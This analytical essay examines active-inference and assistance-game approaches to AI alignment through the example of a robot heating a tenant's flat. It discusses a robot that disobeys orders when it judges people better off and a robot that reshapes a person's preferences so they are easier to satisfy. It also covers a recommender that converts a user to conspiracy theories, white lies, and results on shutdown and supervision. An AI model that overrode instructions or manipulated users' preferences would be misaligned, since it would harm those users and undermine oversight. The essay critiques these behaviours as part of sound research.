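Structure learning means working out from data which hidden things exist, how they affect one another, and what state they are in. A robot in Ana's flat would have to discover that her comfort depends on the temperature, that the heater changes the temperature, and that Ana has her own beliefs about both. The 2024 paper calls an agent "empathetic" if it represents other agents' mental states, whether or not it is kind. If Ana's model has the same structure as the robot's, the robot can reuse its own model to understand her. Otherwise, it also has to learn the structure of her model.

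The researchers see a precedent in computational phenotyping, though that work relies on tasks designed by experimenters.

A robot with a model of Ana could also estimate how well she is doing. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* defines well-being as log model evidence and harm as its negative:

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

Here d is the data the person has at time t, and P(d) is the probability that the person's own model gives to those data. Harm is therefore equal to surprise, which in practice the robot would estimate with variational free energy. Under Ana's preference distribution, a warm evening has a harm of 0.22 and a cold one 1.61. Her forecast for an unheated evening would give 1.20 for warm and 0.36 for cold, so the choice of distribution changes which evening the robot treats as more harmful.

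The researchers note that the definition is fairly established in active inference, and that equations based on it reproduce known behaviour in biological collectives under harm. They describe this support as post hoc. It also concerns how groups react to harm, and does not show that a person who experiences little surprise has a good life.

On this definition, a system is aligned with Ana if its actions are probable under her model. The paper points out that a rock at rest would qualify without helping her. Empathy doesn't guarantee help either, since an adversary could use a good model of Ana to manipulate her. Even a benevolent machine might tell her white lies if they improved her well-being.

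### A formula for Asimov's First Law

To give the machine a reason to help, the researchers turn to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They use the law as an illustration and don't claim that it would solve alignment. Their robot scores each action a by an expected free energy in which the only hidden variable is the person's harm:

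G(a) = KL[P(harm | a, d) ‖ P(harm | d)] + E[−ln P(o | harm, d)]

The first term, the risk, compares the harm the robot forecasts if it takes action a with a preferred distribution of harm, which gives low harm a higher probability than high harm. The second term is the ambiguity of the robot's observations, o, and d is the robot's data so far.

The researchers suggest a preferred distribution that falls off exponentially as harm increases. Suppose the robot chooses a boiler for Ana and can observe her harm exactly. If each extra unit of harm divides the preferred probability by e, her two levels of harm get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the same as her own preferences for warm and cold. The robot then picks the old boiler, as Ana did on risk alone, and leaves her cold one evening in five. It picks the reliable boiler only if the probability falls at least about 1.8 times as fast. The researchers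 say that expected free energy promotes cautious behaviour, but in this example the robot is cautious only if its designer makes the preferred probability fall fast enough.

They also expect the robot to ask questions, such as what a person meant by a request, because asking reduces ambiguity. The formula supports this less firmly than it seems to. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether Ana is comfortable. Watching her face, which it reads no better than chance, has an ambiguity of 0.69. Asking her has an ambiguity of zero if she always answers truthfully. But going into the next room and observing nothing also has an ambiguity of zero, because the lack of a signal is perfectly predictable. The risk is the same in all three cases, so the formula scores asking and leaving equally. A robot that planned further ahead would still ask if the answer could change what it did next.

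The robot looks only as far ahead as it thinks Ana does, so it might not protect her from a danger she can't foresee. With several people, the researchers expect it to adopt the longest horizon among them. They suggest using the same preferred distribution of harm for each person and multiplying the distributions together. If the distributions are exponential, only the total harm counts, so a harm of 2 to one tenant and none to another scores the same as a harm of 1 to each. They leave open which joint distribution to use, which they consider a complex ethical question.

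Asimov's other two laws require robots to obey orders and protect themselves, unless doing so conflicts with an earlier law. The researchers expect a robot to learn both from the First Law. A destroyed robot can't prevent harm, and disobedience is itself harmful because people don't expect it.

In the second argument, whether the robot obeys depends on how confident people are that it will. Suppose Ana tells the robot to leave the heater off because she is worried about the bill, but the robot's model of her doesn't include the bill. It expects her to suffer a harm of 1.19 with the heater off and 0.36 with it on. If she is 95 percent sure that it will obey, disobeying adds 3.00 to the expected harm and obeying adds 0.05, so the robot obeys. If she is only 60 percent sure, disobeying adds 0.92 and obeying adds 0.51, so it switches the heater on. It obeys only when her confidence is above about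 70 percent. Each time it disobeyed, her confidence would also fall, so disobeying again would count as less harmful.

The researchers accept that such agents would disobey explicit orders when doing so makes people better off. They suggest that the agents' abilities may need to be limited until they understand people well enough. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* contains no simulations of these ideas, and its plan needs agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own. Nobody has yet built such agents. The paper cites AXIOM as evidence that structure learning is practical. AXIOM learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, but it didn't have to work out what a person wanted.

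### Prediction and concern in simulated agents

Researchers have simulated simpler agents that predict one another. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) put two agents on a ring of 60 cells, where each had to use a one-bit chemical signal to find food. One agent sensed the signal well (a setting of 0.99) and the other poorly (0.05). Each had a private target and one it shared with its partner. In some versions, the weak agent had theory of mind, meaning it could infer its partner's position and use this to work out its own. In some versions, both agents gave up their private targets, which the researchers called goal alignment. They ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

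| Theory of mind (weak agent) | Goal alignment (both agents) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The strong agent got closer to a target, and faster, than the weak one |
| Yes | No | The weak agent improved, but the pair's joint score did not |
| No | Yes | The joint score improved, but the weak agent did worse than with theory of mind alone |
| Yes | Yes | Both the weak agent and the joint score improved |

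The joint score measured how well the agents' positions matched what the system as a whole expected, so it was likely to improve once both agents pursued only the shared target. The weak agent's gain from watching its partner is more informative, but Kaufmann and colleagues assigned the shared goals and told each agent what its partner wanted. They also set theory of mind to a low value, 0.2, because too much of it could lead an agent to follow an overconfident partner to the wrong place.

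Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave one of two agents theory of mind, meaning separate beliefs about its own situation and about what the other agent believed. In one task, the agents had to swap corners on a 3 by 3 grid. When neither had theory of mind, both headed for the central tile, collided and got stuck. When one had it, that agent predicted the other's route and went round. In a second task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner, and the agent with theory of mind left it to the other and found an apple elsewhere. Pitliya and colleagues illustrate these results with single scenarios and report no averages over repeated runs. The agent with theory of mind also knew the other's goals in advance, and its score contained only its own preferences, so it avoided the collision for its own benefit.

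Prediction without concern is not enough when the agents' interests conflict. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, showed this with the prisoner's dilemma, played for 100 rounds. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent scores an action as:

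G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

Here λ is the weight on the other player's outcome. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating lowers the agent's score by q + 1 points on average and raises its partner's by 4 − q. In a single round, cooperating is the better move only if λ exceeds (q + 1)/5, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on q. If λ is below 0.2, the agent does better by not cooperating, whatever it expects its partner to do.

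The simulation results matched this. Pairs of agents with λ = 0 never cooperated with each other, whether or not they could learn about their partner. Between equally concerned agents, mutual cooperation rose from 20 percent of rounds at λ = 0.3 to 53 percent at 0.4, 83 percent at 0.5 and 95 percent at 0.6. But when an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it ended up 4.99 points behind per round, almost the maximum of 5. It could learn that its partner was selfish, but it kept cooperating because its λ was fixed.

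At λ = 1 an agent counts only the other player's score, as the robot in an assistance game does. But the robot would have to learn the payoffs, which these agents already know. They infer only how their partner tends to behave and how much weight it gives to others. The agents have preference distributions, but Albarracin and colleagues compute their choices directly from the payoffs. The result shows that an agent has to give weight to the other player's score as well as predict its behaviour, and this would also hold for reward maximisers.

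### Equilibria among several agents

Alignment might not require agents to understand one another. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* gives the example of gut bacteria, which are mostly aligned with their host but presumably have no theory of mind. It suggests looking instead for free-energy equilibria, in which every agent minimises its own free energy given what the others do. These equilibria generalise the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, to agents with limited rationality.

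*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) shows that when a free energy defined for the whole group is at its minimum, no agent can improve its own expected free energy by more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. The limit on that amount is inversely proportional to the agents' precision, β. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) develops a related theory, in which an agent's utility is its negative free energy and each possible coalition has its own energy.

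An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. When two selfish agents both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, neither can do better by switching alone, though both would get three times as much by cooperating. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a society could settle into an equilibrium in which a few agents control the others and leave them worse off, and calls for research on what makes some equilibria better than others. Simulations cited in the 2024 paper suggest that populations may converge on a single shared model, so that each agent's goal becomes the group's. That would align people with machines, but possibly by moving people's preferences towards the machines'.

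### Preferences stated in words

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes replacing the numbers in an active-inference model with sentences that a large language model reads and revises. Preferences would be value statements, such as an instruction to keep solutions simple while passing every test. Agents higher in a hierarchy would pass preferences to those below, with human values at the top. The language model would assess each plan in two mathematically equivalent ways, as information gain plus preference and as risk plus ambiguity, and keep reasoning until the two assessments agreed.

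People could read and correct preferences written in words more easily than a matrix of numbers, but words are less precise. "I like the flat to be warm" fits a preference of 0.8 as well as one of 0.99, and those two values lead to different choices of boiler. Wen also warns that models may learn to produce safe-sounding sentences that don't determine their behavior. Preferences could drift from the original constraints too, because a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences when the system's predictions keep failing. Wen wants to measure this drift and proposes experiments on a set of abstract puzzles, but has not run them.

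*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes four principles from Buddhism for aligning AI: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. Emptiness means holding goals and beliefs lightly, which the paper's formula represents by raising the agent's prior to a power α below 1. With α at 0.5, prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling. This would weaken a dangerous fixation, but it would also weaken concern for people if that is a prior too.

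Some active-inference researchers rely on boundless care to keep the system benevolent, and they model it by giving signals of others' distress a high precision. In their formula, this precision affects how strongly the system believes that someone is suffering. The wish to relieve the suffering would have to come from the system's priors about other people's well-being, which the designers would still have to choose.

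Laukkonen and colleagues added contemplative instructions to 100 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that is not an active-inference agent. Most of the six sets of instructions produced significantly safer answers than the unmodified prompts, as graded by another language model. But they did not compare these instructions with an ordinary reminder to be careful, so the improvement may have little to do with the contemplative content.

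### Where the preferences come from

| Proposal | Source of the preferences | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Written by hand; each agent knows its partner's | Simulation |
| *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* | Inferred, by learning the person's model | Argument only |
| Pitliya and colleagues | Written by hand; the agent knows the other's | Simulation |
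| Wen | Stated in language | Argument only |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | General principles, stated in language in the experiment | Prompts to a language model |
| Albarracin and colleagues | Payoffs written by hand; the partner's concern for others inferred | Simulation |

None of these researchers tested their proposals on people. In the simulations, the designers supplied the goals that a helpful machine would have to discover, and the one plan for discovering them exists only as a theoretical argument. Ran Wei and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from recordings of real driving, but they built their model to describe how people drive, not to help them.

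## What changes in an assistance game if the person acts on prior preferences?

Most of the simulated agents in the last section knew one another's goals in advance, but the robot in an assistance game has to learn what the person wants while it helps. In the original game, Ana would know her reward parameters, θ, exactly, and they would never change. If she acts on prior preferences instead, the robot has more to infer, Ana may not know all of it herself, and the robot's help can change it.

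### The rewritten game

| | Original game | Ana acts on prior preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot has to infer | Reward parameters θ | Her preferences (C), her model of the world (A, B and D) and her precision γ |
| How much of this Ana knows | All of it | Perhaps only part |
| When it changes | Never | Whenever she learns, including from evenings that the robot has altered |
| How she chooses | By long-run reward, with some noise or to teach the robot | By expected free energy, so partly to gain information |
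| What the robot maximises | The same reward as Ana | Whatever its designer chooses |

The last row shows the largest change. In the original game, both players receive the same reward, so the robot's objective is fixed before the robot has learned anything. Expected free energy scores one agent's plans using that agent's own beliefs, so the designer has to decide how Ana's preferences should become the robot's objective.

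Each evening the robot starts with a probability for every combination of preferences, world model and precision that it considers possible. Ana acts or answers a question, and the robot uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the combinations that made her behaviour likely. Then the robot acts. If Ana learns her preferences by counting outcomes, that evening's outcome also changes her counts, so her preferences are slightly different the next evening.

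Simulated agents can already do a limited form of this inference. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, each player kept a set of guesses about its partner's tendencies and reweighted them as the game went on.

Ana's curiosity makes it harder to infer her preferences from her actions. Suppose her landlord installs a new heater, and she thinks it is equally likely to work as well as the old one or to do nothing. The robot assigns equal probability to her preferring warmth (0.8) or cold (0.2). She switches the heater on. A robot that assumed she already knew the heater worked would raise its belief that she likes warmth from 50 to 72 percent. But someone who likes cold might also switch on an unfamiliar heater to see what it does. With the novelty term included and a precision of 1, such a person tries it 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a heater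 she knows. Someone who likes warmth tries it 66 percent of the time. The robot should therefore raise its belief only to 59 percent.

### Asking Ana and letting her decide

The best-known argument for assistance games is that a robot unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let the person decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that can act, do nothing, or hand the decision to a person who may switch it off. They prove that the robot always stays under the person's supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

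This argument doesn't need a reward function. Suppose the robot is 60 percent sure that Ana prefers warmth. Heating the flat raises her expected log preference by 0.83 if she does and lowers it by 0.83 if she prefers cold, so heating without asking is worth 0.17 on average. Letting Ana decide is worth 0.50 if she always chooses correctly, and 0.25 if she is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be at a precision of 1. The robot should therefore let her decide. If she is right 70 percent of the time, the robot does better by acting alone once it is more than 70 percent sure, because it then expects its own judgement to be more accurate than hers.

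The argument weakens if Ana doesn't know the preference the robot is trying to satisfy. She may have learned to prefer cold and still tell the robot to heat the flat. If the robot's objective is to satisfy her learned preference, her instructions work against that objective more often than they help, and the robot never gains by letting her decide. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask her only if it expects her answers to be informative about its objective.

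Deliberate signals have a similar problem. The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac designed models a person as knowing her goal, predicting how a naive robot would respond to each of her moves, and making the move that best serves that goal. Ana might switch the heater on to teach a watching robot that she likes warmth, but leave it off when she has forgotten about the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that reading moves as signals makes a robot more responsive even to a person who isn't trying to teach it. With Ana, that would also make it more responsive to choices she makes without thinking.

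Benavoli and colleagues propose a more direct safeguard for shutdown orders. They give these orders strict priority over everything else the robot does for the person, so no other benefit can outweigh them. A preference distribution can come close to this by giving disobedience zero probability, which makes its surprise infinite. But every plan with any chance of disobedience would then score equally badly, so the robot couldn't choose the one with the smallest chance. A utility with strict priorities can still rank those plans.

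### Three objectives for one cold flat

After 18 evenings with a broken heater, Ana's counts are 4 warm and 16 cold, so her learned preferences are 0.2 for warm and 0.8 for cold. When the robot asks her, she says warmth is better. Suppose the robot can make the flat warm or cold with certainty.

The robot could maximise Ana's model evidence, which *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* treats as her well-being. A cold evening scores ln 0.8 (−0.223) and a warm one ln 0.2 (−1.609), so the robot would keep the flat cold. It could instead match her preference distribution and heat the flat one evening in five, or serve the preference she states and heat it every evening.

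| Robot's objective | Warm evenings | Average log evidence under her present preferences | Ana's preference for warmth after 180 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise her model evidence | None | −0.223 | 0.02 |
| Match her preference distribution | One in five | −0.500 | 0.20 |
| Serve her stated preference | All | −1.609 | 0.92 |

Ana's counts change with whatever the robot does, so after 180 evenings with any of the three robots, her learned preference fits that robot's policy at least as well as it did at the start. Someone who met her only then could use that preference to defend whichever policy the robot had followed.

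Matching is the hardest to justify here. Its ratio of one warm evening in five comes from a broken heater and a starting count of one for each outcome, so if the robot reproduces that ratio, it makes the effects of the breakdown permanent.

Serving the stated preference fits the common view that Ana should be warm if she says she would like to be, but her answer isn't a perfect guide either. Kulveit worried that questions may favour one part of the mind over others. People also often construct a preference when asked for one, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that the answer depends on whether they choose, rate or price the options. Ana might say she prefers a warm flat, then choose the cold one when the question mentions the heating bill.

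### Raising the evidence by changing Ana

Log evidence is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the person's model was certain of what happened. A robot can raise Ana's log evidence towards zero by giving her what she expects or by changing what she expects, and nothing in the objective favours the first.

Suppose Ana still has a preference for warmth of 0.8, based on counts of 16 warm evenings and 4 cold ones. The robot can run the heater, which warms the flat nine evenings in ten, or open a window, which makes the flat cold every evening. Ana dislikes the cold at first, but each cold evening makes the next less surprising.

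| Total log evidence | Over 30 evenings | Over 180 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | about −10 | about −60 |
| Open the window | about −22 | about −47 |

A robot that plans for a month runs the heater, but one that plans for a whole winter opens the window. After enough cold evenings, Ana's model predicts a cold flat with near certainty, while the heater still fails one evening in ten. If the heater never failed, the total over 180 evenings would be about −10, and the robot would have no reason to open the window. The robot has an incentive to change Ana's preferences when it can't reliably satisfy them.

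If preferences are expectations that people learn from experience, the robot can change Ana's by controlling her surroundings, without lying to her or persuading her of anything. The objective of matching her preferences has the same weakness, since the robot could move her preference distribution towards whatever it can easily provide. A robot that serves stated preferences might influence what she says she wants.

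Ordinary rewards can also create such incentives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates each showing at −100 until they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and at +100 afterwards. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

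A designer could judge every future evening by Ana's initial preferences. The robot would then gain nothing by getting her used to the cold, but it would also be committed to preferences she might have good reason to abandon. Carroll and colleagues show that this approach doesn't even prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to want to stop.

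### What defenders of active inference can reply

One reply is that some priors cannot be manipulated. Nobody can get Ana used to a core temperature of 35 °C, so a robot that maximised her evidence would never let her freeze, though it could still keep the flat cold and give her a thick jumper.

Large counts also make learned preferences hard to change. If Ana had counts of 800 for warm and 200 for cold, opening the window for 180 evenings would score about −241, compared with −64 for running the heater, so the robot would heat the flat. This is a good reply for people with settled preferences. But a preference that hardly changes over a winter is almost a fixed θ, so the reply works by restoring an assumption of the original game. Large counts also make bad preferences just as hard to change as good ones.

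Another reply is to have the robot plan further ahead, but this helps only if its model of Ana includes the harm that a cold flat may eventually do, such as making her ill or isolating her from friends who no longer visit. In the window example, planning further ahead made the robot's behaviour worse. It also doesn't help if Ana has already learned to prefer cold. Because she starts with more cold evenings than warm ones, a cold flat would surprise her less after any number of further cold evenings than a warm flat would after the same number of warm ones.

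Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rewards in general. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and gives other forms less time to increase reward, but it also leaves out long-term harms. For example, a recommender system that optimizes only one step ahead will show clickbait, because its objective doesn't include the later loss of trust. Changing the horizon therefore doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people.

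The most promising reply is that Ana has preferences about her preferences. In a hierarchical model, a higher level could include the expectation that she is someone who keeps a warm home, and her answer to the robot might come from that level. Suppose that level assigns a probability of 0.9 to her being that kind of person and 0.1 to her being someone who lives in the cold. The total surprise across both levels is then 1.609 + 0.105 = 1.71 for a warm flat and 0.223 + 2.303 = 2.53 for a cold one, so a robot that maximises her evidence now heats the flat. It does so whenever the higher-level probability that she is someone who keeps a warm home is above 0.8.

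Kanwal and Tran provide some support for this picture. They describe people as having short-term wants, practical goals, an identity and abstract values, which can conflict. But they also review evidence that preferences change at every level. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. If Ana stays in the cold flat long enough, she may start to think of herself as someone who doesn't mind it, and her higher-level preference would then match her lower-level one.

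Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of satisfying their current preferences. They accept that some influence is legitimate, as in education or treatment for addiction. Changes in preferences should be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and should leave people more able to act. Heating Ana's flat would probably meet these conditions, because she asked for it and can judge the result, but opening the window to get her used to the cold would not. However, the conditions come from outside model evidence, so a designer who adds them has accepted that maximising evidence isn't enough.

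### Assistance with a goal the person knows

The original game works well when its assumptions hold. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested it in a version of Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

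A standard reinforcement-learning method built at most 7 percent of the house, even after adjustments. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and the assistant then uses those predictions to search possible continuations and choose its move. With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

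Laidlaw and colleagues also tested different ways to model the person. They scored each model by how improbable it made people's real actions, so a lower score is better.

| Model of the person | Score on people building alone | Share of the house built alone in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (two versions) | 12.2 and 6.9 | 79% and 82% |
| Imitates recorded people | 1.9 | 9% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 2.0 | 26% |
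| Real people | – | 25% |

Models that treated people as reward maximisers predicted their actions badly and built much too fast. The best assistants came from a model of the person that starts with what people usually do and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. This resembles an active-inference agent with a term for habits, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test active inference, and their model still contains a reward.

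The robot's task in Ana's flat is harder in two ways. The builders could see their goal on the screen, and it didn't change while they worked. The network also learned to infer goals from behaviour in training games where its guesses could be checked against the true blueprint, but nobody has a record of Ana's true preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in the same way, with a simulated user who has a written task. That user would also have a definite goal from the start.

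### Assistance when preferences change

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preference differ from round to round. The person sees the new preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with the most that any fixed pair of rules could have earned over the same rounds. They give efficient learning methods for both players that reach about 63 percent of this benchmark, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true.

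These guarantees require that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. They fail if an opponent can choose each preference in response to the players' past behaviour. For example, suppose a person has three possible wishes but only two signals. In hindsight, some pair of rules would have satisfied the person's wish in at least two thirds of the rounds, but the opponent can limit the players to half. The players therefore fall short of that pair by at least one round in six on average, however long they play.

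Ana's preferences fall between these cases. They aren't fixed in advance, because they respond to what the robot does, but they follow a simple counting rule instead of working against her. Neither result shows how well a robot could learn to help her. The method also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which Ana's robot doesn't. The benchmark judges each round by the person's preference in that round. This is harmless when the assistant can't affect preferences, but it is also why Bob's system benefited from converting him.

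Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of judging outcomes when a system can influence preferences. The results below come from applying them to the Ana with counts of 4 and 16, using her log preferences as rewards and a planning horizon of 180 evenings. Without the robot, she would leave the heater off and the flat would be warm on three evenings in ten.

| Whose preferences judge an evening | What the robot does |
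|---|---|
| Ana's on that evening | Keeps the flat cold |
| Ana's at the end of the period | Keeps the flat cold |
| Ana's at the start | Keeps the flat cold |
| Ana's on that evening, ignoring all later ones | Keeps the flat cold |
| Those she would have had without the robot | Keeps the flat cold |
| Ana's on that evening, but the robot may not affect how they develop | Leaves the heater to her |
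| All those she could come to have, which must agree that the robot is an improvement | Leaves the heater to her |
| One set that the designer has declared correct | Heats the flat, if the designer chose her stated preference |

Only the last objective leads the assistant to heat the flat, and only because someone has decided that her stated preference should count. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in their own examples, where every objective either allowed undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that it often did nothing. They doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will work for changing preferences, but they point out that people manage to help one another without one.

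Other people's preferences also affect Ana's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer, and so fail to account for later changes in the user or in society. It studies whole populations, where the effect of closer alignment depends on how fast conditions change and how people are connected. For example, if most of Ana's neighbours had robots that kept their flats cold, she might come to see a cold flat as normal even though her own robot heated hers.

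### When Ana can't compare two options

Sometimes a person has no preference for the robot to learn. Ana might have to choose between a warm flat with a higher bill and a cold flat that leaves money for visiting her sister, and find neither better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently on different days. They point out that this happens in the usual training of language models, where people have to pick the better of two answers and can't say that they are incomparable.

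Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If Ana were indifferent, a £1 discount on the heating bill would make her choose the warm flat, but if she couldn't compare the options, the discount might make no difference. Repeated choices between the original options would look the same in both cases.

A preference distribution can't represent this difference. It has to give each option a probability, and with 0.5 for each, the robot would alternate between them. Benavoli and colleagues instead drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options, so the robot can learn that Ana has no ranking here and leave the choice to her.
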